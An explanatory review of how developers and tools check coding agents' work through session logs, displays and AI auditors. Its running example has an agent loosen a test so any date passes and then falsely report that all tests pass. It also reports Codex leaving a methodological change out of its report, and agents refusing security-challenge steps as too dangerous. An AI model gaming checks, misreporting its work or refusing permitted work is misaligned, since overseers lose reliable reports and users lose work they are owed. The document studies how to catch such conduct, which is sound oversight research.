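All three interactive formats did better than ordinary text on both accuracy measures, but they didn't differ reliably from one another. No two formats had a statistically significant difference in time.

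Nine of the ten solutions each student checked were wrong, so calling every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group achieved. With only one correct solution per student, the results also give little evidence of how students judged correct work. Naming the faulty step is a better test because it is hard to do by guessing. The paper also reports exactly the same statistical test result for judgements, faulty steps and time, which is very unlikely for three different measures and may be a copying error.

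The mathematics graph may have succeeded where Magentic-UI's flowchart failed because its boxes contain the values the student has to check. If someone multiplied 60 inches by 120 inches and labelled the result as square feet, the student could compare two boxes and see that the conversion was missing. A flowchart box for "searched the aquarium's website" only names an action, so the reader has to open a screenshot to learn whether the search went well. A graph seems to help when it puts the information needed to check a claim next to the claim, which agrees with Fok and Weld's argument about verifiability.

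The experiment doesn't show which feature produced the improvement. The interactive formats also kept the problem in view beside the solution, listed the problem's main values and gave each one a colour. Two of them showed one step at a time, but the program-like format did not and scored about as well, so revealing steps gradually is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

In a survey for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), eight of nine users said they sometimes or often reviewed a model's reasoning. The researchers chose these users for their experience, so the result doesn't show what most people read.

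### Experiments on coding agents

The evidence on coding agents is newer and mostly narrower in scope. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) compares VibeTrace, which displays a run visually, with the native logs of OpenCode, a coding agent. Twenty people answered questions about ten excerpts from real coding sessions. The paper concludes that VibeTrace helped them understand the runs, locate errors and work out their causes more efficiently than the logs did.

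*XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) turns the raw trace of a failed run into a structured explanation. In a human evaluation that also included raw traces, these explanations did better than those written by a general-purpose model. This evaluation and the experiments with Hutter and Pradel's debugging tool support using organised displays rather than raw logs.

But explaining a known failure differs from deciding whether a run has failed. In the debugging part of Hutter and Pradel's study, participants had 12 minutes to find the cause of a failure they already knew about, such as the agent being unable to connect to the container where it was supposed to build a project. In the invoice run, the user has no such warning and must first suspect that something is wrong. A display can be excellent for tracing a known fault without giving the user any reason to suspect one.

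The case for checking outcomes is also somewhat weaker for coding agents, because a run can pass a test suite, which is an automated checklist, despite a poor process. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites research by Sahoo and colleagues in which 10.7% of successful runs in one sample had a deficient process, such as blind retries, missing verification or disordered work. The citing paper gives the steps of a run to an AI reviewer, so it doesn't test whether they help people. Blind retries may do no harm to the final code. Missing verification matters more, because an agent that skips it may get the next change wrong. A checklist can cover this if it includes conditions on the process, such as "ran the full test suite after the last edit".

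### Showing a little first

In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) made an early case for applying progressive disclosure, the principle behind collapsed tool calls, to explanations of AI. They built the E-meter, a program that rated how positive a piece of writing was. One version showed a single gauge for the whole text. The other also coloured each word to show how it affected the rating.

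A hundred people tried both versions. They expected the one with coloured words to be more accurate, but no longer thought so after using it. Their comments suggested that the colours were distracting and undermined the simple rules they had formed about how the program worked. After a second study, Springer and Whittaker recommended starting with simplified feedback, which would hide possible errors while users formed an idea of how the system worked. In further experiments for a journal version, they found that people were more likely to consult the details, and learned more from them, while still forming that idea.

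This research offers limited support for collapsing an agent's steps. The first study compared how people rated two versions of a program, but didn't test whether they could tell the program's accurate ratings from its inaccurate ones. The E-meter was wrong by about 16 points out of 100 on average, so people may have been right to think less of it when they saw the coloured words. Hiding errors at first can make a mood gauge more pleasant to learn, but a display that someone uses to decide whether to send out invoices shouldn't hide them.

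Showing details in stages, known as progressive disclosure, may not make them less tiring to read. In a more recent experiment, *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) gave 32 people short or detailed descriptions of the data behind an AI system, with and without progressive disclosure. People preferred the detailed versions although they took more mental effort. Progressive disclosure didn't effectively reduce that effort. It did make people feel that they had learned more, but that isn't evidence that they would catch more errors.

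Participants in the Magentic-UI studies did ask for an overview with details underneath, so the principle has some appeal for agent traces. Choosing what goes in the overview is hard, because people who see nothing odd there often look no further. For the invoice run, "One test changed, full test suite not run since the last edit" would give readers two reasons to open the details, while "Fixed the date parsing, 34 tool calls" is only slightly shorter and gives them none. A program could derive the more useful line from the logged commands and edits, without relying on the agent's account, though none of these experiments tested such a line.

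## Reviewing a background agent's session after it has finished

Suppose a user hands the invoice bug to a background agent in the evening and finds a pull request the next morning. The agent made the same 34 tool calls, but nobody was there to press Esc at call 9, when it opened the retired module. The reviewer starts with the pull request's description and diff, and has to decide whether to open the session log too.

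A reviewer who waits until the run is over can search the whole record in any order, already knowing how it ended. But any effect outside the repository has already happened, and the reviewer depends on a log that may be incomplete, private or gone.

### How closely developers watch a run

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 who used coding agents for work at least weekly, 12 of them daily. The developers rarely watched a run. The few who looked at the action log or the model's reasoning mostly skimmed it, and some noticed trouble only from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. The developers said much more about reviewing the work afterwards, for example by going through the diff file by file or testing the result.

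Wu and colleagues cite these interviews in their Trace2Flow paper as evidence that developers review more than they monitor. The evidence is thin for a general claim, because twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and they gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly. The researchers think this is why watching seemed unnecessary. Stepping in also didn't always help. One developer redirected an agent but couldn't get it back on track, so they had to stop it, improve the prompt and start again.

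*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a larger and newer survey, found more watching. Of the 203 developers questioned in August and September 2026, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, 56% inspected diffs, and only 20% logged or audited the agent's actions. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because someone who glances at the screen twice an hour could truthfully say they watch and intervene. "Logging or auditing" also sounds more formal than opening a session log, so more than 20% may open one. Both studies rely on developers' accounts of their own habits.

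Few people seem to want to watch an agent continuously. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users, of whom 11 preferred to check in at milestones and two wanted to hear only about something risky or unexpected. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review.

### What reviewers use instead of the log

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had four shortcuts for reviewing finished work. Each would fail on the invoice run.

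| Shortcut | Why it fails on the invoice run |
|---|---|
| Treat the agent's plan as an account of what it did | "Repair the date parsing" sounds right whichever module the agent reads |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct | The loosened test passes with any date |
| Skim the output and summary for anything odd | The wrong module's name is one letter short |
| Trust the agent in unfamiliar code | A newcomer can't tell which module is current |

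The researchers regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. The survey supports this view, since 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents produce. Even among developers who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. A background agent may not ask for approval at all, in which case the log is the first place anyone sees its commands.

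The Trace2Flow interviews show how a reviewer who skims can miss an error. One participant accepted the faulty screening of job applicants because the folder held three CVs and the final sheet had three rows, one of them marked as a fit. The number of rows was right, but the agent had misjudged a candidate's location.

Among participants who had only the chat window and no graph, those who compared sources judged 6 of 10 runs correctly, far more than those who looked only at the output. With the graph, participants recalled 94% of the agent's main steps, compared with 78% without it, but remembering the steps didn't always lead them to the right judgement.

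### Whether the log reveals more than the diff

Some developers pass part of this work to other agents. According to *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), they delegate review more than any other kind of supervision, and some look at a change themselves only after several rounds of review by agents.

*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* tested whether such AI reviewers find more when they have the log. The reviewers examined 339 code changes that agents wrote for 113 programming tasks. The researchers scored their findings against 882 review comments, which a model had written by comparing each change with a reference solution.

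| What the AI reviewer had besides the repository | Share of the 882 comments it matched, on average |
|---|---|
| Diff | 23.0% |
| Diff and full log | 25.9% |
| Diff and the messages from the log, without tool calls | 29.0% |
| Diff and a map of questions linked to logged events | 30.4% |

The full log helped reviewers only a little, and they did slightly worse with it on code written by GPT-5.6 Sol. They retrieved only about a tenth of the log's text. The map helped most with faults that made a task fail its official tests. For those faults the share rose from 22.9% to 40.4%, though this is based on only 51 comments.

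A session log can help a reviewer decide what to test, even when the agent's messages in it are wrong. In one case, an agent added a new way of converting data and wrote in a message that it would still apply any custom conversion rules. An AI reviewer tested this with a rule that always returned 999, and the new code ignored the rule and returned 1.

Reviewers with only the diff didn't receive the user's request, which the log contains, so some of the log's advantage may come from knowing what the task was. A human reviewer usually learns that from the pull request. The score also ignores false alarms. The experiment gives a reason to search the log for claims worth testing, but it doesn't show that people would find more faults by reading it.

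### GitHub Copilot's cloud agent

Copilot's cloud agent works in a temporary environment on GitHub's servers. Its log shows the model's reasoning and the tools it used to explore the repository, make changes and check them, according to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*.

Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) collected 635,886 sessions from GitHub's cloud agent platform, nearly all of them Copilot's, for *AgentLogs*. They found that the stored record contains the prompt and every tool call with its inputs and result, but that GitHub's web page shows an abridged version. The average session with a log had 45.6 tool calls, including, by the paper's percentages, about 18 file operations and 17 shell interactions. A reviewer who only wants to know which tests ran therefore has a manageable number of rows to check in a typical session, although some sessions are much longer.

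In March 2026, GitHub added the setup steps to this log. They show Copilot copying the repository and starting its firewall, and include the output of any setup commands the project has defined. Previously, users had to look for that output in the more detailed logs of GitHub Actions, the service that runs the session. Setup problems can change how a reviewer should interpret test results. If setup fails to start a database, for example, the tests that need one may be skipped, so a run with no failures doesn't show that they would pass. The same update also collapsed subagents' activity by default, so a reviewer has to expand it to see their steps.

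Each commit, or saved set of changes, has a line in its message that begins "Agent-Logs-Url" and links to the session log. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* calls this link permanent. The reviewer still has to search the session for the step that produced a particular line of code. Copying the repository copies the link but not the log, which stays on GitHub's servers. Copilot's commits also carry a "Verified" label, which confirms the commit's signature but doesn't show whether anyone checked the code.

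A pull request can have several logs. The tasks that Richards and colleagues collected averaged about 1.7 sessions, and 42% of all sessions started from a comment or review on a pull request. Suppose a colleague asks Copilot to handle two-digit years as well. Copilot starts a new session in a fresh environment and runs the full test suite, which passes. A reviewer who reads only this second log will find no fault in it and won't learn that the agent loosened the test in the first session.

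GitHub doesn't say in its guide how long it keeps these logs. Users can archive a cloud session but can't delete it. Most of the dataset's logs from late 2025 were still available about ten months later. More than 54,000 of its sessions date from about two weeks in November and December 2025, and only about 2% of all sessions had no log when the researchers collected the data in late September 2026, judging by the paper's averages.

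GitHub shares cloud sessions by default with anyone who has access to the repository. For a public repository, this means everyone.

### Devin's timeline and command history

The Progress tab in Cognition's agent Devin shows shell commands, code edits and browser activity in one view, according to the company's *Devin session tools*. The user can open a step to see its details, or use the command history to see every command with a preview of its output.

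A reviewer can also click a command in the history to go to that point in the session, which turns later commands grey. In the invoice run, a reviewer who clicked the full `pytest` run would see the narrower one greyed out below it. The Progress tab should show the edit made between the two runs, and that edit is why "All tests pass" has no support.

This comes closer to a replay than Copilot's log does. A replay is most useful when the evidence was on a screen, such as a web page that has since changed or a button in the wrong place. For code, the reviewer can get some of the same benefit by checking out one of the agent's commits and running the tests, though this doesn't recover edits that the agent made and undid between commits.

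Devin's users can also drag along the timeline to restore the agent's files and memory from an earlier point, a feature introduced in Cognition's *Sept 24 product update* (2024). It is meant for trying again, so the command history is better for a reviewer who only wants to look. For reviewing the finished change, Cognition redesigned the Changes tab in July 2026, with a permanent file list beside full-width diffs.

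The user can request an analysis of a completed session, and the analysis takes about a minute. According to Cognition's *Session Insights* in May 2026, it lists problems by impact and puts the main events on a timeline, with serious problems in red and useful results in green. It can report wrong assumptions about the code as well as failed builds, so it might catch the retired module, but Cognition gives no figures there for how often it misses a problem. The analysis also rates the session's size by the computing it used and the number of messages the user sent, but a short session can get a good rating and still produce a wrong repair.

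### Claude Code's transcripts and other cloud agents

Claude Code stores the transcripts of local sessions on the user's disk, so a colleague who reviews the pull request doesn't have them. In *A new way to extract detailed transcripts from Claude Code*, Willison (2025) released a program that turns them into web pages. The command `uvx claude-code-transcripts` lists the local sessions, and the user picks one to convert into an index page with a summary and further pages with the full detail. Adding `--gist` publishes the pages through Gist, GitHub's service for sharing short files, and produces a link.

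Willison built the tool because his conversations with Claude now contained the decisions he used to record in issue comments. When he copied sessions from the terminal, he lost details that Claude Code doesn't show by default, such as thinking, so exporting the stored transcript is better than copying the screen. A colleague can read and search the exported pages but can't step through the state of the files. Claude Code keeps subagents' steps in separate files, so the user should check that the export includes them.

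Willison found it harder to get transcripts out of Claude Code on the web, the version that runs on Anthropic's servers. His tool fetches them through a private interface that he worked out from the program's code, and he warned that this method might stop working.

A team that uses Codex's cloud version or Cursor's cloud agents can test how much of a session's log remains available. One person finishes a task, a colleague tries to open the log, and both try again a month later.

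| Product | What the record contains | How long it lasts | Who can open it | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot's cloud agent | Prompts, reasoning, tool calls and results | No period stated; users can't delete it | Anyone with access to the repository | No; each commit can be tested separately |
| Devin | Commands with output, edits, browser activity | Not stated with the tools | Not stated with the tools | Yes, through the command history |
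| Claude Code, local | Messages, tool calls and results | While the files remain on the disk | The user, unless they export it | No |
| Copilot's local history in VS Code | Messages, replies and file paths | Until the user deletes it | The user, unless they share it | No |

### How records disappear

VS Code's most detailed record of an agent's work is in the Agent Debug Logs panel. According to Microsoft's guide as of June 2026, the panel covers only the current VS Code session, and its contents are lost after a restart. A developer who closes the editor in the evening therefore can't use the panel the next morning to find out why the agent changed a test.

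VS Code also keeps a searchable session history, which does survive a restart but contains less. In June 2026, VS Code's *Query session history with chronicle* gave a limit of 1,000 characters (roughly 170 words) for each user message and 5,000 for each reply. If a long request ends with "Do not change the existing tests", the history could lose that sentence, and a reviewer would not learn that the agent had broken an instruction by changing them.

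By November, VS Code's *Save, sync, and query session history* no longer mentioned these limits, so they may no longer apply. The history still records file paths, but according to both guides it doesn't record commands with their output. For the invoice run, it could show that the agent opened `date_format.py` but not that an edit came after the full test run.

A copy in the cloud may be missing too. The June guide described syncing to the user's GitHub account as on by default. In November it was off by default and labelled experimental, so someone who read the earlier guide could rely on a backup that doesn't exist.

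It is safest to export an important session as soon as it ends. VS Code can save the prompts and responses as a JSON file, and its Copy All command also includes the thinking steps and tool calls. Copy Final Response is a poor choice for a review because it copies only the text after the last tool call, which in the invoice run is the message with the false claim about the tests.

### Keeping sessions beside the code

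A record lasts longer and is easier to find if it is attached to the code. Willison does this informally by linking his commits to published transcripts. Developers can also install Entire, a tool that logs their agents' sessions and saves checkpoints in the repository. Richards and colleagues describe SWE-chat, a dataset built from these checkpoints, with nearly 18,000 conversations from 707 repositories. It also records whether the person or the agent wrote each line of committed code.

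With this approach, a session enters the dataset only if the developer commits the checkpoint, which Richards and colleagues say favours successful runs. The dataset may therefore omit the two abandoned repairs that would explain why the third looks so odd. GitHub's platform, by contrast, logs a session whether or not anyone merges the result.

Colleagues don't necessarily use the stored sessions. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* looked at public projects with sessions recorded through Entire and found few human review comments on the changes, so it couldn't base its study on those projects. It remains unclear whether stored sessions improve human reviews.

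### Secrets in a shared log

A session log can contain sensitive data that the code changes don't. If an agent opens a file of passwords, the tool result contains them, even if the diff doesn't. A failing test can print a real customer's invoice to the log. About a fifth of the developers surveyed by Wu, Wermke and colleagues often let agents read secrets or other sensitive files without close review, although 68% were very or extremely concerned about leaking secrets.

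VS Code removes secrets that match known patterns or values before it syncs a session, but its guide warns that the filter may miss some. The filter could also miss a customer's name and bank details, because they may not resemble an access key. If the user turns off sync, earlier copies stay on GitHub until the user deletes them.

The risk is greatest with cloud sessions on public repositories. Richards and colleagues were able to publish 75 million log entries without asking the developers because GitHub already displayed the sessions to everyone. If a password appears in such a log, the user should change it first, since someone may already have copied it. Before sharing an exported transcript, the user should search both the messages and the tool results for passwords, keys and customers' names.

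### From the commit to a decision

1. **Collect the logs.** For a Copilot branch that started from `main`, this command lists each commit with the link to its log:

   ```
   git log main..HEAD --format='%h %(trailers:key=Agent-Logs-Url,valueonly)'
   ```

The best time to review a session is before merging, because the links to it can disappear if someone combines the commits into one and edits the message. If the agent ran on a colleague's machine, the reviewer can ask for an export.

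2. **Read the diff and write down what it leaves open.** For the invoice repair, two questions are enough: "Did the full suite run after the last edit?" and "Which date module did the agent read?" With questions like these, the reviewer knows what to search for.

3. **Decide whether to open the log.** Skip it if the change meets the conditions given earlier for relying on the diff and a new test run. Otherwise open it. An unusually long run or a session that ended in an error is also worth opening. If there are several sessions, include the one in which the agent made the doubtful edit.

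4. **Check the environment, then the order of events.** Make sure that setup finished and that no important tests were skipped. Find the last edit and see which commands came after it. Then look at the paths of the files the agent read, and expand the subagents if one of them did the reading.

5. **Choose what to do with the change.**

| What the reviewer finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| The log and the code support the claim | Merge |
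| The log is missing or doesn't answer the question | Repeat the check; a missing log is no evidence either way |
| A small fault in a sound repair | Ask for a correction, then review the new diff and the new session |
| A repair based on the wrong module | Close the pull request and start again, naming the right file in the task |
| A command that changed something outside the repository | Inspect and repair that effect first, because rejecting the code won't undo it |

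## Finding the few steps that matter in a long log

The log of the invoice repair has 34 tool calls and is short enough to read in full, but many logs are not. *Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)* reports that a single transcript can have hundreds of thousands of tokens, about the length of a thick novel, so a reviewer has to search it.

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, many of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (2026) for researchers who test AI systems. Much of their advice also suits someone reviewing a single coding run.

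### Start from the claim

Dubois and colleagues start with the purpose of the search and later turn a broad question into signals that a log can contain. For example, "Why did the agent fail?" might become "Did any command return 'command not found'?" A reviewer can likewise turn the conditions for merging a change into signals to look for in the log.

| Claim | What the log should contain |
|---|---|
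| "All tests pass" | A successful run of the full suite after the last edit |
| "Fixed the date parsing" | A read of the module the software uses, and a test for 3 April that failed before the repair and passes after it |

### Filter by kind of call

Reads and searches make up 20 of the 34 calls in the invoice run. They change nothing, so the reviewer can start with the calls that could have done damage or gone wrong.

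| Kind of call | What to look for | In the invoice run |
|---|---|---|
| Writes | Changes to tests, settings or files outside the task | Row 26 edits a test |
| Deletions | Data that the agent can't restore | Any of the 7 commands could contain one |
| Network access | Uploads, messages, installed packages | 2 page fetches, and possibly some commands |
| Failures | What the agent did next | None |
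| Retries | The same command again with a narrower scope | `pytest`, then `pytest` on one file |

Filtering only by tool name misses changes made through the shell. The command `sed -i` edits a file and `git checkout` can undo an edit, but the log lists both as commands. The reviewer should therefore read all seven commands in full.

A failure matters mostly because of how the agent responds to it. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) had Codex compare a new optimisation method with a saved baseline on 24 problems. The program hit a Windows permission error, and Codex switched to a fallback that ran the problems one at a time. The fallback used a single stream of random numbers for all the problems, while the baseline had used a separate stream for each, which made the comparison unfair. Codex's report mentioned the fallback but not the change in randomness.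 In a second run with an added review step, Codex restored the separate streams, and the new method still outperformed the baseline.

Searching for particular words is less reliable than filtering by type. Dubois and colleagues wanted to know why a model had done unexpectedly badly on 40 security challenges. In a few runs, they saw the agent decline important steps as "too dangerous". They then searched the agent's messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which found some refusals but missed others because models refuse in many ways. Finding no matches is stronger evidence that something didn't happen when the search is for a standard program error, such as "permission denied".

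### Compare the last edit with the last test

This check needs only the edits and commands, in order. If the log has one line per call, a single command prints the last three:

```
grep -E ' (Edit|Run) ' run.log | tail -n 3
```

For the invoice run, the result is:

```
30  Run    pytest                           212 passed
33  Edit   importer/importer.py
34  Run    pytest tests/test_importer.py      9 passed
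```

Rows 30 and 33 are enough to reject the claim "All tests pass" as it stands, because the last full test run came before the last edit.

In other projects, the reviewer first has to work out which command runs all the tests. For example, `make check` might run them all, while `pytest -k dates` runs only those whose names match `dates`.

### Look for steps that should be there

A list of calls shows only what the agent did, so the reviewer has to search for missing steps by name. In the invoice run, a search for `date_formats.py` finds nothing. The search should cover tool results as well as call targets, because the agent could have seen the file through a command such as `cat importer/*.py`. It should also cover any subagents' logs.

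A test can pass even when the step it checks never happened, so someone who looks only at the test results won't notice. In another case from Sun and colleagues, Codex had to confirm that a program could reach an outside service. All four checks passed and Codex reported success, but the program had reused a stored response and made no live request.

### Read a sample of the rest

The searches described so far find only problems the reviewer thought to look for, but reading a sample can turn up others. Dubois and colleagues mention AgentHarm, a safety benchmark whose error messages showed the model a file path containing `/benchmark/`. The path revealed that the task was a test, and researchers discovered the leak only later.

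They suggest reading the start and end of some transcripts, and about five turns on either side of anything interesting. In the invoice run, the five calls on either side of row 26 should show what the agent was trying to do when it loosened the test. These calls include the full test run in row 30.

### The same search at 3,400 calls

Suppose a run has 3,400 calls in the same proportions: 1,400 reads, 600 searches, 500 edits, 700 commands and 200 page fetches. The times below assume the same pace as before, 34 rows in half a minute.

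| Check | 34 calls | 3,400 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the last edit with the last full test run | One search | One search |
| Find out whether the agent opened `date_formats.py` | One search | One search |
| Scan all the commands | 6 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Scan every row | 30 seconds | 50 minutes |

The first two checks take barely any longer, because the computer does the searching. Scanning the commands takes a hundred times as long, although grouping identical ones can shorten the list a lot. A longer run also usually ends with more claims, and each needs its own search, so the reviewer may have to check only those that would change the decision to merge.

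Random sampling changes most. If a fraction *f* of the calls has a certain fault, the chance that a random sample of *n* calls includes at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Random sampling is a good way to find an agent's habits but a poor way to find a single bad edit in a long run. A sample of 10 calls from a run of 3,400 has only a 0.3% chance of including one particular call, such as the edit that loosened the test, compared with 29% in a run of 34. But if the agent ignores a warning in 5% of its calls, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including an example, however long the run is.

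### Tools that rearrange the log

AgentStepper, Hutter and Pradel's debugging tool, splits a log into two conversations and shows them side by side in chronological order. One contains the requests to the model and its replies, and the other contains the tool calls and their results. A model summarizes each message in a sentence that focuses on what is new since the previous message. The developer can open the full text or compare two messages to see what changed.

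AgentStepper also saves the state of the code after every tool call, so each change has its own diff. This helped people find a fault that is easy to miss in a log, where a tool reported success although it hadn't changed the code. Three of the five people who used AgentStepper found it, compared with one of the six who read the raw logs. A filter for writes would have listed the call as an edit, so the reviewer should also check that an important edit appears in the diff.

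During a live run, a developer can pause before or after each event, change a prompt or a tool result, and see how the agent responds. Hutter and Pradel had to change 39 to 42 lines of code in each of three agents to connect them. That is little work for an agent developer, but users of a commercial product usually can't change its code.

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) offers four views of the same run: a feed of reasoning and tool calls, a timeline of how long each activity took, a debugging log with token counts, and the terminal commands. Eight people answered questions about one run with AgentGUI and another with the agent's own dashboard. They took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with the dashboard. They answered 93% of questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, although one very low dashboard score accounts for some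 of that gap. Participants had to find specific facts, and the quiz included directions on where to find that kind of information. The study therefore shows that people can look up facts faster with AgentGUI, which is only part of reviewing a run.

AgentGUI can also have a model audit the run. The model splits the task into criteria, then checks the transcript and the agent's files for evidence that each one was met. If any are unmet, the agent resumes work with the audit's comments. Zhao and colleagues tried this with small models that had to produce 15 files from a fictional patient's records. After one audit, the completion rate rose from 44% to 78% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 92% to 98% for one with 9 billion. But the scoring program checked only whether the files existed. Audits that help with missing files may still overlook errors in existing ones, and the invoice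 run had no missing files.

Docent, a tool from the research lab Transluce, searches many runs at once. In June 2026, Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) announced that it was in public alpha. According to Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a database query first selects the transcripts, and a model then reads each one separately to answer a question, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist. Another step can group the answers by cause.

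The query always selects the same transcripts from the same data. Users can read it to see what it leaves out, which matters because the model can't find anything in the excluded transcripts. According to Transluce's *Docent Agent*, users can also ask for a complete investigation, which produces a report that cites the runs behind each claim.

*Introducing Docent* reports that Docent found agents on the InterCode benchmark trying to use software packages missing from their environment. Adding the packages raised GPT-4o's solve rate from 68.6% to 78%. This shows that the search found a real problem, but not how many others it missed. Docent is better suited to a team that wants to know how often its agents loosen tests than to a reviewer with a single pull request.

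### Learning from users' complaints

To measure how well a model picks out the important steps, researchers need to know which steps those are. Sun and colleagues used complaints from real users. Their FeedbackTrace data contain 100 Python programming sessions from SWE-chat, the dataset of sessions that developers recorded with Entire. They prepared each one as follows:

1. Find a message in which the user objects to something the agent did. The user might correct it, reject its approach, report a failure or revise a requirement.
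2. Trace the objection back to the agent's decision. In one example, the agent's cleanup could delete saved data that the user wanted to keep.
3. Cut the log just before the objection. The model being tested sees only what came earlier.
4. Write down what the agent decided, what effect this had and what the user should have been able to confirm, and attach the evidence.

The complaint helps locate the decision, but it can't count as evidence because a reviewer would not have had it at that point. Sun and colleagues also excluded sessions where they found a second decision of this kind, so each remaining session has one right answer.

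A piece of evidence is either a paragraph from one of the agent's messages or a tool call with its result. The evidence is sufficient if it directly supports every fact in the description, and minimal if removing any piece would leave a fact unsupported. Sun and colleagues allowed at most two pieces, and narrowed the description if two were not enough. A tool call without a successful result proves only that the agent tried to do something.

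If the user of the invoice repair later complains, "You changed the test so that any date passes," row 26 alone is sufficient evidence, because its diff shows the old and new assertions and its result confirms the edit. The claim that all tests pass is harder to check from a few rows. Rows 30 and 33 show a full test run followed by an edit, but they can't show that no other full run came later. Someone has to search the rest of the log to confirm that.

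### How well models pick the steps

Sun and colleagues gave eight models the logs, told them that each log contained a decision the user should confirm, and asked them to choose one or two pieces of evidence. The models chose at least one correct piece in 34% to 55% of the sessions.

The researchers then used a program to group each user request in a log with its tool calls and replies. The program kept the original text and its position, so a reader could still trace each step. Every model did better with the grouped logs, and the range rose to between 37% and 61%.

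Under this scoring, a model got no credit for choosing a different step that proved the same fact, but it needed only one right piece even when the answer had two. The models also ran with reasoning turned off or set to low, so they might do better with more reasoning.

The models did worst on the longest logs, which are the ones people would most like to avoid reading. Averaged over three of the models, the success rate with the original logs was 67% in the shortest third of the sessions and 42% in the longest third. Typical lengths in those groups were about 9,500 and 86,000 tokens. Rearranging the longest logs raised the rate to 53%. Long sessions may be harder for other reasons too.

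Sun and colleagues also examined the cases in which the same three models failed to identify or fully describe the decision. In every case, the model had received the right evidence with the rest of the log but failed to recognise what that evidence meant, so more of the log would not have helped. Choosing evidence was hard even for a model that could see the user's complaint. When it drafted the reference answers, human reviewers changed its choice of evidence in 36 of the 100 sessions.

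### What a reviewer gains and risks

If a model picks the right steps, the reviewer has much less to read. In the HANSEL study of web agents, about a quarter of the steps were evidence, and in FeedbackTrace, proving a decision takes at most two pieces of evidence.

The main risk, as with HANSEL, is a missed step. Sun and colleagues tested how often three models raised an alert, using 50 sessions that contained a decision worth showing to the user and 50 that did not. These are the results with the rearranged logs:

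| Model | Alerts when there was such a decision | Alerts when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% |

Luna missed few of the decisions but flagged nearly everything, so its alerts saved hardly any reading. GLM-5.3 flagged much less but missed almost half of the decisions.

Most sessions may contain nothing to report. Suppose one in ten contains a decision the user should see. At the rates in the table, GLM-5.3 would flag about 20 of every 100 sessions, and only about 5 of those alerts would be justified. It would also miss 4 or 5 such decisions among the 80 sessions it didn't flag. A session without an alert would still have about a 6% chance of containing a problem, down from 10%, and that reduction doesn't justify skipping the review of a payment system.

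Missed steps are also hard to notice within a single run. Suppose a model shows the reviewer of the invoice repair only rows 30 and 33. Those rows are a good choice, and the reviewer sensibly runs the full suite again. All the tests pass because the loosened assertion accepts any date, so the reviewer merges the change without having seen row 26.

The reviewer should therefore run the fixed searches first, because the reviewer knows what they cover. A model is more useful for questions that no filter can express, such as whether the agent made a choice the user might have objected to. The reviewer can then sample from the steps the model did not pick. It would also help if a program listed what the model had left out, in a line below the model's selection. For the invoice run, "Not shown: 4 edits, 1 of them to a test" would be enough for the reviewer to find row 26.

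## Testing whether a display lets people check the work

A line such as "Not shown: 4 edits, 1 of them to a test" should help a reviewer find a loosened assertion, but its designer can't be sure until people have tried it on runs with known errors. Product teams usually find it easier to measure which display people like, how often they open a collapsed row, and how long they take. A display can do well on all three measures while its users still accept faulty work.

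### Preference and clicks

People can believe that a display helps them find errors when it barely does. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how well each display helped them identify problems in the agent's answer. Participants rated HANSEL 4.00 out of 5 on average and the ordinary source links 2.57, but they corrected only slightly more of the wrong answers with HANSEL. Anthropic's statement that most users preferred Claude Code's collapsed view is therefore weak evidence that the view helps them find errors.

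Ratings of trust also don't measure whether people can check the work. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people accept correct AI advice and reject wrong advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, they point out that someone can trust a system and accept its mistakes, or distrust it and have to use it anyway. Preference still matters because people turn off a display they dislike.

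Clicks are harder to interpret. Suppose users open 2% of the lines labeled "Read 14 files". They may not need the file names, or opening the line may be too much trouble. A team can find out by making the names easier to see for a random half of its users, for example by showing the names when the pointer rests on the line. If those users look at the names far more often than the others do, the effort of opening the line was deterring people.

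A high rate is ambiguous too. Some of HANSEL's users opened its evidence pages in a separate browser, and six of them said the built-in page was too small to read.

### What Anthropic's usage data show

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code users with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Experienced users also turned on full automatic approval more often. Its use rose from roughly 20% of sessions among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets this to mean that people stop approving each action and instead watch for moments to step in. It adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, which need more input.

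Users may interrupt for reasons other than catching an error. In 32% of interruptions the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Claude classified the interruptions, and Anthropic's researchers could not read the conversations for privacy reasons. The study gives no figures for how often people expanded a row or how many errors they found.

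A team could not judge Claude Code's switch from file names to counts by comparing interruptions before and after it. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, around the time of the switch, and new users interrupt less, so the rate could have fallen even if the new display changed nobody's behaviour. Settings also affect the rate. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, because sessions pause less often.

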